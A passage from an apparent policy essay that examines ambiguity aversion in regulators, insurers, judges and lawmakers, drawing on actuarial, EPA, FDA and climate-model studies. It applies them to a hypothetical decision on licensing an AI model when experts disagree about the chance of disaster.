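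This result is closer to the licensing problem than any urn bet is, because the losses are unlikely and many copies of the same AI model could fail for the same reason. If the regulator raised its average estimate of 4.05 per cent by two-thirds, it would act on 6.75 per cent and delay the model. If it maximised expected utility using the unadjusted average, it would permit the model.

Of the 70 actuaries whose notes explained how they had reached their prices, 20 charged only the expected loss, 30 calculated the expected loss and then set a higher price without explaining the difference, and 15 multiplied the expected loss by an explicit safety factor. One of those 15 turned an expected loss of 10 cents into a price of 12 because of a "20% hedge". Another, who priced two risks, added more than 40 per cent for a 1 per cent chance of loss but only 25 per cent for a 65 per cent chance. These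 adjustments look like rules of thumb, and the actuarial literature that Hogarth and Kunreuther reviewed gave little guidance on how large they should be.

Insurers also have reasons for caution that a regulator may not share. One actuary worried about ruin, a "substantial hit to earnings" and the reaction of directors and the trade press. Competition also exposes insurers to the winner's curse. When nobody knows the true probability, the insurer that underestimates it most will offer the lowest price and win the customers, so a sensible insurer adds something to its estimate. Actuaries may have followed these habits when pricing an imaginary warranty, just as people may bring a distrust of strangers' bets to the laboratory. If so, a regulator that copied their prices would be allowing for an insurer's business concerns as well as any dislike of ambiguity.

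### Imprecise and conflicting estimates

Insurers have also helped to test whether conflict between experts is worse than an imprecise estimate. Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, asked 80 American insurers, mostly actuaries, to set a premium for home insurance. A fire, flood or hurricane would cost the insurer $100,000 for each damaged home. Two firms had estimated the yearly probability of damage, and their answers took one of three forms:

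| Firms' estimates | Typical one-year premium (geometric mean) | Median premium |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both say 1% | $1,281 | $1,000 |
| Both say between 0.5% and 2% | $1,596 | $1,500 |
| One says 0.5%, the other 2% | $1,668 | $1,925 |

Premiums were about 25 per cent higher for an imprecise estimate than for an agreed one, and 30 per cent higher for conflicting estimates. Cabantous and colleagues conclude that insurers are averse to both kinds of ambiguity.

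The difference is partly due to the choice of numbers. The average of 0.5 and 2 per cent is 1.25 per cent, above the agreed estimate of 1 per cent. An insurer who trusted the firms equally and did not dislike ambiguity would therefore expect to lose $1,250 a year instead of $1,000, or 25 per cent more. The typical premium was 1.28 times the expected loss both when the firms agreed on 1 per cent and when they gave a range, and 1.33 times when their estimates conflicted.

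Cabantous and colleagues tried to correct for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, and still found significant aversion to both kinds of ambiguity. But they subtracted $1,125 in the ambiguous cases, when the correct figure is $1,250. With the correct figure, premiums exceed the expected loss by an average of $632 for agreed odds, $857 for a range and $823 for conflict. These averages still point towards ambiguity aversion, as do the medians, but the gaps between the ambiguous cases and agreed odds are over a third smaller than the ones they tested. The experiment is therefore modest evidence of ambiguity aversion, and the size of the effect depends heavily on whether one uses the mean or the median.

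Insurers showed no consistent sign of finding conflict worse than imprecision. Across all three hazards, they charged 4.5 per cent more for conflict, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45). They charged somewhat more for conflict for floods and hurricanes, but not significantly more. For fires they charged 8 per cent less, which was just significant (p = 0.049).

The insurers' opinions of the two firms varied with the hazard too. When the firms agreed on an exact probability of fire, all 26 insurers in that group thought both firms were competent, compared with only 15 of 25 when the firms disagreed. Insurers have plenty of data on house fires, so they probably expected good analysts to reach the same answer. For hurricanes, disagreement made almost no difference to the firms' reputation. About half of the insurers found it unusual that two firms had agreed on an exact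 figure, compared with a third when the firms agreed on a range.

AI disasters are more like hurricanes than house fires because there is no long record of them. Officials who know this may not think less of AI experts for disagreeing, and might be more suspicious if a panel agreed on a precise probability such as 4.05 per cent.

### Judges and security officials

None of these studies shows whether people who avoid ambiguity in their own bets also do so in official decisions. *How Do Judges Think About Risk?* (Viscusi, 1999) comes closer, with a sample of almost 100 judges. The judges had many of the usual biases about risk, but these mostly did not affect their attitudes to risk decisions in court. The exceptions included ambiguity aversion, misinterpreting negligence rules, and judging accidents with hindsight.

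Judges may have to decide whether a regulator was entitled to delay the release of an AI model, or whether a company was careless to release one. Viscusi found that judges avoided many of the mistakes that jurors make, but still made systematic errors about unlikely events with large losses. Viscusi recommends more judicial review and more advice from expert risk analysts. That should help with such errors, but may not help with ambiguity if the analysts disagree as widely as AI experts do.

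In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017) ran survey experiments with national security professionals, who often receive vague assessments such as "likely" instead of numbers. When the assessments used numbers, the professionals were less willing to support risky actions and more willing to gather information first.

Simple ambiguity aversion would predict the opposite, since an exact probability should make a risky action more attractive than a vague one. But the experiment wasn't a clean test of it. A reader can take "likely" to mean 60 or 90 per cent, so replacing it with a number may change how probable the outcome seems as well as how precise the estimate is. The result does suggest that an AI regulator could become more cautious simply because its advisers start to use numbers. Friedman and colleagues also found that when the professionals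 had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made their overconfidence worse, especially among those who were least accurate.

Officials may find it even harder to use information about how reliable an estimate is. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) notes that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence" separately from probability. This is a practical problem for Hill's confidence-based rule, which needs experts to rank their estimates by confidence.

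### Legislators and AI policy

Nobody appears to have published an Ellsberg-style experiment with AI regulators, elected politicians or central bankers. The largest experiment on AI policy with lawmakers did not measure ambiguity aversion.

In late 2021, two political scientists worked with an AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States (Schiff and Schiff, 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). Some legislators received a story, such as one about the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after an error by facial recognition software. Others received expert information with a fact sheet, and a control group received only basic information about the think tank. The emails also differed in whether they stressed economic and international competition or social and ethical effects.

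The researchers recorded who clicked the links and who registered for or attended an online seminar. Stories raised engagement by 30 per cent over the control emails, and expert information was about as effective. Legislators were just as interested in social and ethical effects as in economic ones. Legislators from states that had not passed AI laws were more likely to engage.

At most, this experiment shows that lawmakers' attention does not depend on having statistics. It does not measure ambiguity attitudes, because no legislator had to choose between known and unknown odds. Nor does clicking on a link show that a legislator would vote for a stricter law. A legislator may take an interest in a danger because of one vivid case and never ask whether its probability is known, in which case their attitude to ambiguity would have little effect on their interest.

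Schiff (2025), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, used case studies and a survey of 129 legislators from 44 states to examine how AI became a partisan issue. Partisanship affects how laws pass, but the study doesn't show how legislators respond to disputed probabilities. Party loyalty could hide their attitudes to ambiguity, because a legislator who votes for a precautionary law may just be following the party.

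### What an experiment on AI licensing would need

The studies of professionals each cover only part of the regulator's problem:

| Study | Participants | Chance of the event | What was at stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Berger and Bosetti | 80 climate policymakers | About 50% | Winning €50, with one person in 50 paid |
| Aydogan and colleagues | 84 actuaries | About 50% | Winning €200, with one person in ten paid |
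| Hogarth and Kunreuther | 469 actuaries | 0.1% to 10% | Imaginary losses for a manufacturer |
| Cabantous and colleagues | 80 insurers | 0.5% to 2% | Imaginary losses for an insurer |

The experiments with real money offered small private gains at even odds, while the questions about rare losses used hypothetical money. People often treat gains differently from losses, and likely events differently from unlikely ones, so the 57.5 per cent of Paris policymakers who avoided ambiguity may not be the same people who would avoid it when licensing an AI model. None of the losses was on the catastrophic scale that worries AI experts.

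The participants were also volunteers, and people who agree to answer questions about probability at a busy conference may be more comfortable with numbers than their colleagues. They all decided alone, in a few minutes. An AI regulator would usually have staff and lawyers to consult, public comments to consider, and a minister or legislature to answer to. These influences could weaken an official's personal attitude to ambiguity, by forcing the agency to write down its calculations, or strengthen it, by making everyone afraid of being blamed for a disaster.

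A more useful experiment would give officials the licensing example. Half would read that both experts put the chance of disaster at 4.05 per cent, and half that one expert puts it at 0.1 per cent and the other at 8 per cent. Everything else, including the experts' qualifications, would be the same. The officials would then permit, restrict or delay the model, first alone and then after a discussion with colleagues. If those who saw the disagreement were less likely to permit the model, the difference would be a direct estimate of how much expert conflict affects the decision. Reliably detecting a difference of 15 percentage points would require about 170 officials in each half, more than four times as many as Berger and Bosetti interviewed in Paris.

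## What the record of regulators and insurers shows

Officials and insurers make real decisions about rare, serious harms that no experimenter could stage. These decisions are harder to interpret than bets on urns in experiments, because an official also has to obey the law and may be blamed for the result.

### Choosing the higher estimate

*The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) described how US agencies dealt with uncertain health risks. If one set of assumptions implied that a chemical would cause cancer in 1 person in 100,000, and another implied 1 in 10,000, most agencies would use the higher figure, even if it was much less likely to be right. The Environmental Protection Agency aimed for a "plausible upper bound" on cancer risk, and its senior officials rarely saw the rest of the range, which usually went down to zero.

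Suppose scientists think there is a 90 per cent chance that the risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 10 in 100,000. The average risk is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the higher figure, which the agency would use. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend using the average and letting policymakers decide separately how much to spend on safety.

They use two chemicals to illustrate the danger of relying on the higher figure. Chemical A causes cancer in 1 person in 10,000 each year. Chemical B has a 95 per cent chance of being harmless and a 5 per cent chance of causing cancer in 1 person in 1,000. An agency that looks only at the upper bound will prefer A, as would an agency applying maxmin. But B's average risk is 1 in 20,000, so choosing A doubles the expected number of cancers.

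But the agencies did not follow maxmin consistently. When EPA decided in 1985 to cut lead in petrol, critics warned that this could increase emissions of benzene, which causes cancer. EPA had estimated the benzene risk from workers who breathed over 1,000 times more of it than the public, and applied the result to the whole population. For lead, it counted only effects that researchers had documented near current levels of exposure, and it counted heart disease only among white men aged 40 to 59. An agency that simply disliked ambiguity would have used high estimates for both. EPA seems to have had one procedure for cancer and another for everything else.

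### Stacked cautious assumptions

A risk estimate usually multiplies several uncertain quantities, so small exaggerations compound. Nichols and Zeckhauser point out that doubling each of five factors makes the estimate 32 times too high.

An analyst may instead set each factor at its 95th percentile, a value it has only a 5 per cent chance of exceeding. Suppose there are three independent factors, each lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If all three curves have the same standard deviation, σ, the calculation is:

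1. On the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645σ above its median.
2. Multiplying the factors adds their logarithms, so the product is 3 × 1.645σ = 4.935σ above its median.
3. The standard deviation of the sum is only √3 × σ = 1.732σ, because independent factors are rarely all high together.
4. The estimate is therefore 4.935 / 1.732 = 2.85 standard deviations above the median, which is about the 99.8th percentile.

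The analyst may have wanted a 1 in 20 chance of underestimating the risk, but the real chance is about 1 in 450.

Superfund is the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste sites. *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser, 2015) reports a 1999 finding by James Hamilton and Kip Viscusi that the combined effect of several assumptions could push EPA's risk estimates for the programme beyond the 99th percentile. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) lists some of the assumptions. To assess polluted groundwater, analysts typically assumed that someone would drink two litres of it a day for 30 years. The averages were 1.4 litres and nine years, so these two assumptions alone raised the estimated risk almost fivefold. Analysts also used high figures for the chemical's concentration and its power to cause cancer.

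*Conservative Versus Mean Risk Assessments* (Viscusi and colleagues, 1997) recalculated the risks at 141 sites using average values for concentration, years of exposure and the amount people swallow. EPA's estimates were 27 times higher. Among the 67 sites with suitable data in the Superfund reform study, EPA's assumptions put 94 per cent above a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000, the level that normally required a clean-up. With average values, 54 per cent were above that level, and most of the others fell in a range where officials could choose whether to require one.

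EPA's staff replied to such criticism in *Examination of EPA Risk Assessment Principles and Practices* (2004). They accepted the stacking arithmetic for factors that vary equally, but said that factors rarely do in practice. They gave the example of a chemical whose concentration varies a thousandfold while the other factors vary by about 25 per cent. If there are two other factors and all three are lognormal, setting each at its 95th percentile puts the product at roughly its 97th percentile, compared with the 99.8th if all three varied equally. Setting the concentration at its median and the other two at their 95th percentiles puts the product at only about its 58th percentile.

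This is a good reply to the general claim, but it doesn't explain the 27-fold gap. The 95th percentile of a lognormal quantity is never more than about four times its mean. A figure 27 times the mean must be at or above the 99.5th percentile, however widely the quantity varies. Individual sites will differ, and real risks may not be exactly lognormal, but a gap this large suggests that EPA often went well beyond its own target, which allowed 5 to 10 per cent of exposed people to face more than the intended risk. *The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* (1993) had already argued that EPA's guidance overshot this target.

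The same problem could affect estimates of AI risk. An analyst might multiply the chances that a model can help to design a weapon, that someone tries to use it this way, that the safeguards fail and that the attack succeeds. If the product of the best estimates is 0.5 per cent, doubling each of the four factors "to be safe" raises it to 8 per cent, the worried expert's figure in the licensing example. A regulator who then applied maxmin would add caution to an estimate that already included it.

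### What drove the clean-up decisions

Superfund's caution was expensive. Hamilton and Viscusi (1999), in *How Costly Is "Clean"?*, examined 150 sites and found that most clean-ups would prevent fewer than 0.1 cases of cancer each, at a cost of over $100 million per case prevented. A single site in Sunnyvale, California, accounted for 652 of the 731 cancers projected in the 1997 study over 30 years without any clean-up.

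In *The Superfund Debate* (2000), a review for Issues in Science and Technology, Probst objects that this research measured benefits mainly in cancers avoided. At mining sites, which are among the most expensive to clean up, the main danger is often nerve damage from lead. Probst also argues that counting total cases is a value judgement, because it gives little protection to a few people at high risk. Both objections make the clean-ups look less wasteful, but they don't explain why EPA was so cautious.

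In *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, Viscusi and Hamilton (1999) analysed clean-up decisions at 130 sites. Regulators' target risk levels depended largely on political factors and on mistakes in judging risk. The regulators showed signs of anchoring, or staying too close to a starting figure, and of judging dangers by how easily examples came to mind. They also treated risks to possible future residents like risks to current residents. This could reflect a focus on the worst case, but EPA guidance at the time encouraged analysts to consider future residents. Clean-ups became cheaper after the agency changed its policy on future land use in 1995.

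Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper studied over 100 Superfund sites and found that the EPA preferred permanent solutions but also tried to limit costs. At larger sites, it appeared willing to spend up to $40 million extra to burn polluted soil instead of sealing it in place. Ambiguity aversion may well explain this choice, since nobody knows how likely a seal is to fail over several decades. But the EPA may also have been following Congress, which told it in 1986 to favour permanent remedies.

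EPA was sometimes more cautious than the law required. Viscusi and Hamilton note that no statute required it to base its Superfund estimates on unusually high exposures. Other laws do require caution. For example, EPA's staff cite one that mandates an extra tenfold safety margin for pesticide residues that could harm children.

### Drug approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can make a mistake by approving a harmful drug or by refusing a useful one. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that it worries too much about harmful approvals. They describe the value of a drug for a deadly disease as:

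i − wr

Here, i is the chance that the drug saves a patient, r is the chance that it kills one, and w is how much a death from the drug counts compared with a death from the disease. A regulator who wants as many patients as possible to survive sets w at 1. If w is 1.5, a drug that kills 10 per cent of patients has to save at least 15 per cent.

They also suggest that the FDA may set separate limits for safety and effectiveness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drug must kill no more than 5 per cent of patients and save at least 5 per cent. The agency would reject a drug that saves 30 per cent and kills 6 per cent, but accept one that saves 7 per cent and kills 4 per cent, even though the rejected drug would save eight times as many lives on balance. This kind of caution does not depend on ambiguity, because it occurs even when everyone knows the probabilities.

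For many years, patients in other countries often received new drugs first. At least 29 countries had approved the cancer drug oxaliplatin before the United States did in 2002. But the gap narrowed after a 1992 law let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews:

| | Earlier | Later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median approval time, standard drugs | 22 months (1993) | About 12 months (2003) |
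| Median approval time, priority drugs | 14 months (1993) | About 6 months (2003) |
| New US drugs approved first in the US | 28% (before the 1992 law) | 50% (after a further law in 1997) |

The new review procedures did not formally lower the standards for safety or effectiveness. A shortage of money and staff therefore probably caused part of the earlier delay, so slow approval alone is weak evidence that officials disliked ambiguity.

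Viscusi and Zeckhauser admit that the FDA's conservatism about drugs is "not well documented". The clearest example they give of the agency relying on cautious estimates concerns seafood after the BP oil spill. They do have some evidence about officials' motives. When they ran a training course for the FDA in the early 1980s, they asked why officials would not rely on their own best estimates of uncertain side effects. Most answered that they did not want to be responsible for the next thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that had caused severe birth defects in Europe. This sounds more like fear of blame than a dislike of unknown odds. (Viscusi and Zeckhauser also argue that the FDA should welcome some uncertainty because it can learn from experience.)

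There are also signs that the FDA is too lenient. It let the diabetes drug Avandia stay on the market despite considerable evidence linking the drug to heart attacks, while European regulators removed it. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, although ten of its eleven outside advisers had voted that the evidence of benefit was inadequate and the eleventh was unsure. Doctors may also prescribe approved drugs for uses the FDA has not assessed, and in 2001 about 73 per cent of such prescribing had little or no scientific support.

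The number of withdrawn drugs does not by itself show whether the FDA is too strict. Of 548 new drugs approved between 1975 and 1999, companies or the FDA withdrew 16. Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue that an agency that has to withdraw very few drugs is almost certainly too strict. But they also think the FDA is reluctant to admit mistakes, which would keep withdrawals low even if it had approved too many drugs.

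By applying a uniform standard of evidence, the FDA may be too cautious about drugs for desperate patients and not cautious enough about others, whatever its officials feel about ambiguity. Regulators conventionally accept a 2.5 per cent chance that a useless drug will pass a trial. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2019), Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting useful ones. They calculated that the best figure was about 24 to 28 per cent for pancreatic cancer, but only 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer.

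### Insurers and AI

Insurers pay for their own mistakes, so they have a stronger financial reason than most regulators to judge risks accurately. Some are trying to avoid covering AI risks. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from some business policies. Berkley's proposed exclusion applied to any actual or alleged use of AI. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy terms for US insurers, began offering wording that lets insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover.

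Other insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London introduced cover for legal claims caused by faulty AI tools. This cover pays out only if a tool performs worse than it did at first, for example if a chatbot's accuracy falls from 95 to 85 per cent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which also launched in 2025, combines insurance with an audit of the customer's AI agents.

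Correlated losses are enough to explain many of the exclusions, although ambiguity could also be a reason for them. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a known 1 per cent chance of losing $1 million because of an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect to pay about $100 million, and almost certainly between $70 million and $130 million. If all the customers use the same model, and it has a 1 per cent chance of failing for everyone at once, the expected payment is still $100 million, but the insurer might have to pay $10 billion. An insurer that could not survive such a loss would refuse the business even though it knew the odds exactly. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could pay for one very large AI loss but not for thousands at the same time.

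When an exclusion also covers isolated harms, such as one chatbot libelling one person, a lack of past claims is a more likely reason than correlated losses. An insurer without data may fear that its best estimate is too low, or that the customers most eager for cover have the worst systems. Armilla's policy deals with this by measuring each tool first, which suggests that some insurers will accept AI risks once they can test them. But insurers may also sell AI cover separately just to charge for a risk that older policies covered by accident.

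The filings may also make insurers look more cautious than they are. AIG said at the time that it had no plans to use its exclusions, and insurers can choose whether to adopt Verisk's wording. Insurers' prices would be more informative. If insurers worry mainly about correlated losses, premiums should rise with the number of customers who depend on the same model. If they worry mainly about missing data or ambiguity, premiums should fall as claims records grow, even when average losses stay the same. To isolate ambiguity aversion, researchers would need to vary only how much the experts agree, as Hogarth and Kunreuther did in their survey of actuaries.

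### Inferring attitudes from decisions

A regulator's decision to delay an AI model doesn't show its reasons for delaying. In the licensing example, a maxmin regulator delays, but so does one who uses the average estimate and counts losses from a disaster 1.6 times as heavily as other losses. For the second regulator, permitting the model is worth 0.9595 × 50 − 1.6 × 0.0405 × 950, or about −13.6 billion, and delaying it is worth about −0.3 billion.

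The extra weight could come from loss aversion or from fear of blame. A law or a well-connected competitor could lead to the same decision. These causes would have different effects if the circumstances changed:

| Reason for delay | Likely decision if both experts said 4.05% | Change that could end the delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ambiguity aversion (maxmin) | Permit | Experts agree on the average |
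| Law requires the highest credible estimate | Permit | A new law |
| Loss aversion | Delay | Officials come to see lost benefits as losses too |
| Fear of blame | Probably delay | Legal protection for officials |
| Lobbying | Delay | Opponents no longer gain from delay |

Even these predictions can overlap, because disagreement may increase the fear of blame. An official who approves a product against an expert's written warning is easier to criticise than one who followed a consensus. Viscusi and Zeckhauser describe a survey in which 91 US judges imagined running a drug company. The old drug was known to kill 1 patient in 100,000. The best estimate for the new drug was 1 in 150,000, but scientists' views ranged from no deaths to 1 in 50,000. Fifty-seven per cent of the judges chose the old drug, mostly because they thought the new one would expose the company to more lawsuits. They may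 not have disliked ambiguity themselves, but expected juries to dislike it.

Viscusi, Huber and Bell (2019), in *Responsible Precautions for Uncertain Environmental Risks*, found that US households would pay about $150 a year to remove any one of three poorly understood hazards from their drinking water. The FDA banned one of these, the chemical BPA, from baby bottles in 2012, when manufacturers could easily use other plastics. The EPA did not regulate another, traces of medicines in tap water, which would have been very expensive to remove. The public's worry was similar in both cases, so it cannot explain why regulators treated them differently, but the cost of acting might.

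When Viscusi and Hamilton wrote in 1997, a company had to prove that a new drug was safe before selling it, while EPA had to prove that an industrial chemical was harmful before keeping it off the market. If officials treated equally uncertain drugs and chemicals differently, the burden of proof would be a more likely cause than their personal attitudes.

To measure ambiguity aversion directly, researchers would need cases with the same average risk, benefits and costs but different amounts of disagreement, all decided by the same officials under the same law. They would also need records of lobbying, press coverage, and applications that companies withdrew or never made because they expected a refusal. Comparing decisions before and after officials gained legal protection would help separate ambiguity aversion from fear of blame.

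Few agencies keep records that separate how worried experts are on average from how much they disagree. If an agency records only a "plausible upper bound", the two can't be separated, because the bound rises with both. An AI regulator could avoid this problem by recording each expert's estimate before every decision, along with the expected benefits and the reasons for the decision.

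## Economic models of caution, learning and delay

Regulators' records seldom show whether ambiguity aversion caused a delay. But researchers can isolate its effect in an economic model by changing the decision-maker's attitude to ambiguity while keeping the benefits, harms and expert estimates the same. Ambiguity aversion increases caution in some models and reduces it in others. When people can learn about a danger, disagreement between experts may also be a reason to wait or to go ahead, even for someone who does not mind ambiguity.

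### Climate policy under ambiguity aversion

Climate economists have studied the question in detail because they have many rival estimates of the same quantities. In *Ambiguity and climate policy*, Millner, Dietz and Heal took 20 published estimates of how much the planet eventually warms if carbon dioxide in the air doubles. They weighted the estimates equally and used DICE, a standard model of the economy and the climate, to calculate the effects of cutting emissions. They then valued the cuts with the smooth ambiguity model.

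That model gives extra weight to the worst estimates, so an ambiguity-averse planner cuts emissions more if cuts do the most good under those estimates, as they would if the main danger is a very sensitive climate. The planner would cut less if cuts did the least good in the worst cases.

The size of the effect depended on how much damage warming does in the model. Millner and colleagues expressed the benefit of a policy as a permanent percentage rise in consumption. Emission cuts designed to limit carbon dioxide to twice its pre-industrial level were worth 0.63 per cent to a planner with no ambiguity aversion and 0.76 per cent to one with five times the ambiguity aversion that the study treats as representative. The difference is small because, in DICE, even 5°C of warming costs only 6.5 per cent of world output. The 20 estimates therefore lead to almost the same economic growth, which leaves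 the planner with little ambiguity about the outcome.

Millner and colleagues repeated the calculation with a steeper damage function from the economist Martin Weitzman, which gives the same loss as DICE at 2.5°C but 25 per cent at 5°C. With this function, the policy was worth tens of per cent of consumption, and ambiguity aversion made a large difference. No civilisation has experienced 5°C of warming, so there are no data on its economic effects, and whether ambiguity aversion matters much here depends on a guess about them.

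Ambiguity aversion had no effect when the planner's relative risk aversion, η, was 1, a value economists often use. This follows from how the model combines ambiguity aversion with risk aversion, and in a model that combined them differently, ambiguity aversion could have an effect even when η is 1. In a simplified version of the model, ambiguity aversion lowers the planner's discount rate by an amount proportional to |1 − η²|, which is zero when η is 1.

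*Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, by Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, uses an earlier survey of 12 climate scientists to study one catastrophe, the collapse of the Atlantic current that carries heat north from the tropics. Of the 11 scientists who gave estimates, three saw no chance of collapse at any level of warming in the survey. The others disagreed little about mild warming but widely about severe warming. At 6°C, two of them put the chance at 90 per cent.

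For an ambiguity-averse planner, cutting emissions therefore both lowers the average chance of collapse and keeps the world at temperatures where the experts roughly agree. Berger and colleagues measured disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities, and showed that ambiguity aversion tends to increase cuts when larger cuts reduce this variance. They also tested whether planners would make larger cuts simply because the future is ambiguous, as some people save more when their income is uncertain. This effect was tiny with realistic numbers.

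They then added the collapse to DICE, assuming that it would permanently cost 20 per cent of output. The table shows how much lower the best level of emissions to 2100 was than in the standard model without a collapse:

| Relative risk aversion | Ambiguity-neutral planner | Ambiguity-averse planner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 13.4% | 16.6% |
| 1 | 15.3% | 18.8% |
| 4 | About 23% | 26.6% |

Ambiguity aversion added three or four percentage points to the reduction in each case. Most of the reduction came from including the catastrophe at its average probability, which a planner who maximises subjective expected utility would do anyway. The effect of ambiguity aversion also depended on the assumed loss. With risk aversion at 4, raising the ambiguity parameter from its lowest to its highest level changed the result by 8.1 per cent in the main version, by 1.3 per cent if a collapse reduced output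 by 10 per cent, and by 19.8 per cent if it reduced output by 30 per cent.

### When the precaution is the disputed part

The licensing example resembles these climate models because caution makes the outcome depend less on which expert is right. The two experts' estimates differ by 79 billion for permitting the AI model and by 31.6 billion for restricting it, but they agree on the value of delay. An ambiguity-averse regulator will therefore find restriction and delay more attractive than a regulator who averages the estimates would.

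A small change to the example reverses this. Suppose both experts put the chance of disaster at 4 per cent but disagree about a safety filter that costs 6 billion. One thinks the filter would halve that chance, and the other thinks it would do nothing. Permitting the model without the filter is worth 10 billion. Permitting it with the filter is worth 24 billion if the first expert is right and 4 billion if the second is. A regulator who averages the two gets 14 billion and requires the filter. A maxmin regulator compares the worst cases, 4 billion with the filter and 10 billion without, and permits the model without it.

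The same reversal can occur in climate policy. KeAi's *Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions* (2025), a publisher's summary of a model by Peixin Liu and co-authors, reports that aversion to ambiguity about the climate's sensitivity or about economic damage leads to larger emission cuts, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of the cuts leads to smaller ones.

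The value of many AI precautions is also disputed. Experts may disagree about whether a safety test detects deception, or whether a delay in one country just moves development to another. In such cases, ambiguity aversion by itself does not favour the precaution. The regulator has to compare how much experts disagree about what will happen if the precaution is taken with how much they disagree about what will happen if it is not.

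### Keeping options open

Neither of these climate studies models gradual learning. Millner and colleagues compare a world where the ambiguity disappears after 30 years with one where it lasts forever, and Berger and colleagues leave learning out. Yet the chance to learn is one of the oldest economic arguments for caution. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, considered irreversible decisions, such as building on a wilderness. Someone who will know more later should be more willing to preserve the land than the average costs and benefits suggest, because preserving it now still allows building later. Economists call the extra value of the reversible choice its option value.

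Suppose the company in the licensing example wants to publish its model for anyone to download, after which nobody could recall it. A study before the release could establish which expert is right. A regulator who trusts both experts equally would value immediate release at 9.5 billion. If the regulator waits for the study, there is an even chance of learning that the optimist is right and permitting a model worth 49 billion, and an even chance of learning that the worried expert is right and stopping the release at no loss. The average is 24.5 billion, so waiting is worth up to 15 billion more than releasing now.

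This regulator has no ambiguity aversion. If both experts had said 4.05 per cent and a study could reveal nothing more, the regulator would permit the model at once. Disagreement can therefore justify a delay under the standard theory, provided someone can use the time to find out which expert is right.

Ambiguity aversion actually makes the study less valuable in this example:

| Regulator | Best choice without the study | Value if the study is free | Most it would pay for the study |
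| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected utility, equal trust | Permit (9.5) | 24.5 | 15 |
| Smooth ambiguity, a = 0.01 | Restrict (7.6) | 21.5 | About 14 |
| Smooth ambiguity, a = 0.1 | Delay (0) | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| Maxmin | Delay (0) | 0 | 0 |

The maxmin regulator judges a study by assuming that the worried expert is right. The study would then only confirm that the model should stay off the market, so the money would be wasted. The regulator would pay for a study only if even the worst estimate left some chance of a result that supported release. Maxmin can therefore make a temporary delay permanent, because it gives the regulator no reason to pay for the evidence that could end it.

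The option-value argument also depends on which choice is harder to undo. If a company runs the model on its own computers and can switch it off, early release gives up less flexibility. Delay can also cause irreversible harm, for instance to patients who die before a useful system reaches them. A delay has no option value if nobody can learn anything until the model is in use.

### The case for trying the unknown

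Viscusi and Zeckhauser use learning to argue for the opposite policy. They compare two treatments that a patient can take in each of two periods, where a healthy period is worth 1 and a sick one 0. The first treatment is known to work half the time, so over two periods it is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The second has an unknown success rate, which could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent with equal likelihood. Its average is also one half, but the patient can learn from the first period:

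1. Half the time the second treatment works. By Bayes' rule its chance of working again is then two-thirds, so the patient stays with it. The two periods together are worth 1 + 0.667 = 1.667.
2. Half the time it fails. Its chance of working next time is then only one-third, so the patient switches to the first treatment, which is worth 0.5.
3. The average is 0.5 × 1.667 + 0.5 × 0.5, or about 1.083. Viscusi and Zeckhauser round along the way and get 1.085.

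The unknown treatment is better because the patient can continue with it if it works and stop if it doesn't. In a single period the two treatments would be equally good, and the advantage almost disappears if people already have a lot of evidence. After 100 successes in 200 trials, one more success raises the estimated success rate only from 50 to 50.2 per cent.

The same reasoning applies to side effects. In another of their examples, a drug's risk will turn out to be 10, 5, 1 or 0.1 per cent, with an average of 1 per cent. If the regulator withdraws the drug whenever the risk proves to be 5 or 10 per cent, the drug has a 90 per cent chance of staying on sale, and its average risk in those cases is about 0.28 per cent. Patients do better in the long run than they would with a drug known to have a 1 per cent risk. The company does worse because it may lose its product. An official who fears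 blame would also prefer the known risk, which will never force an embarrassing withdrawal.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser show that the unknown option can still be better when the first failure kills everyone, leaving no chance to drop an option that fails. They change the example so that a failed treatment is fatal and anyone who survives both periods also gets a third. The known treatment is still worth 1, but the unknown one is worth about 1.17, even though the patient never switches.

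The licensing example shows why. Suppose a regulator permits ten releases, each with the same chance p of a disaster, and one disaster would end everything. If everyone knows that p is 4.05 per cent, the chance of getting through all ten is 0.9595¹⁰, or about 0.66. Now suppose that p is equally likely to be 0.1 or 8 per cent:

- If p is 0.1 per cent, the chance of no disaster is 0.999¹⁰, or about 0.99.
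- If p is 8 per cent, it is 0.92¹⁰, or about 0.43.
- The average of the two is about 0.71, which is higher than 0.66.

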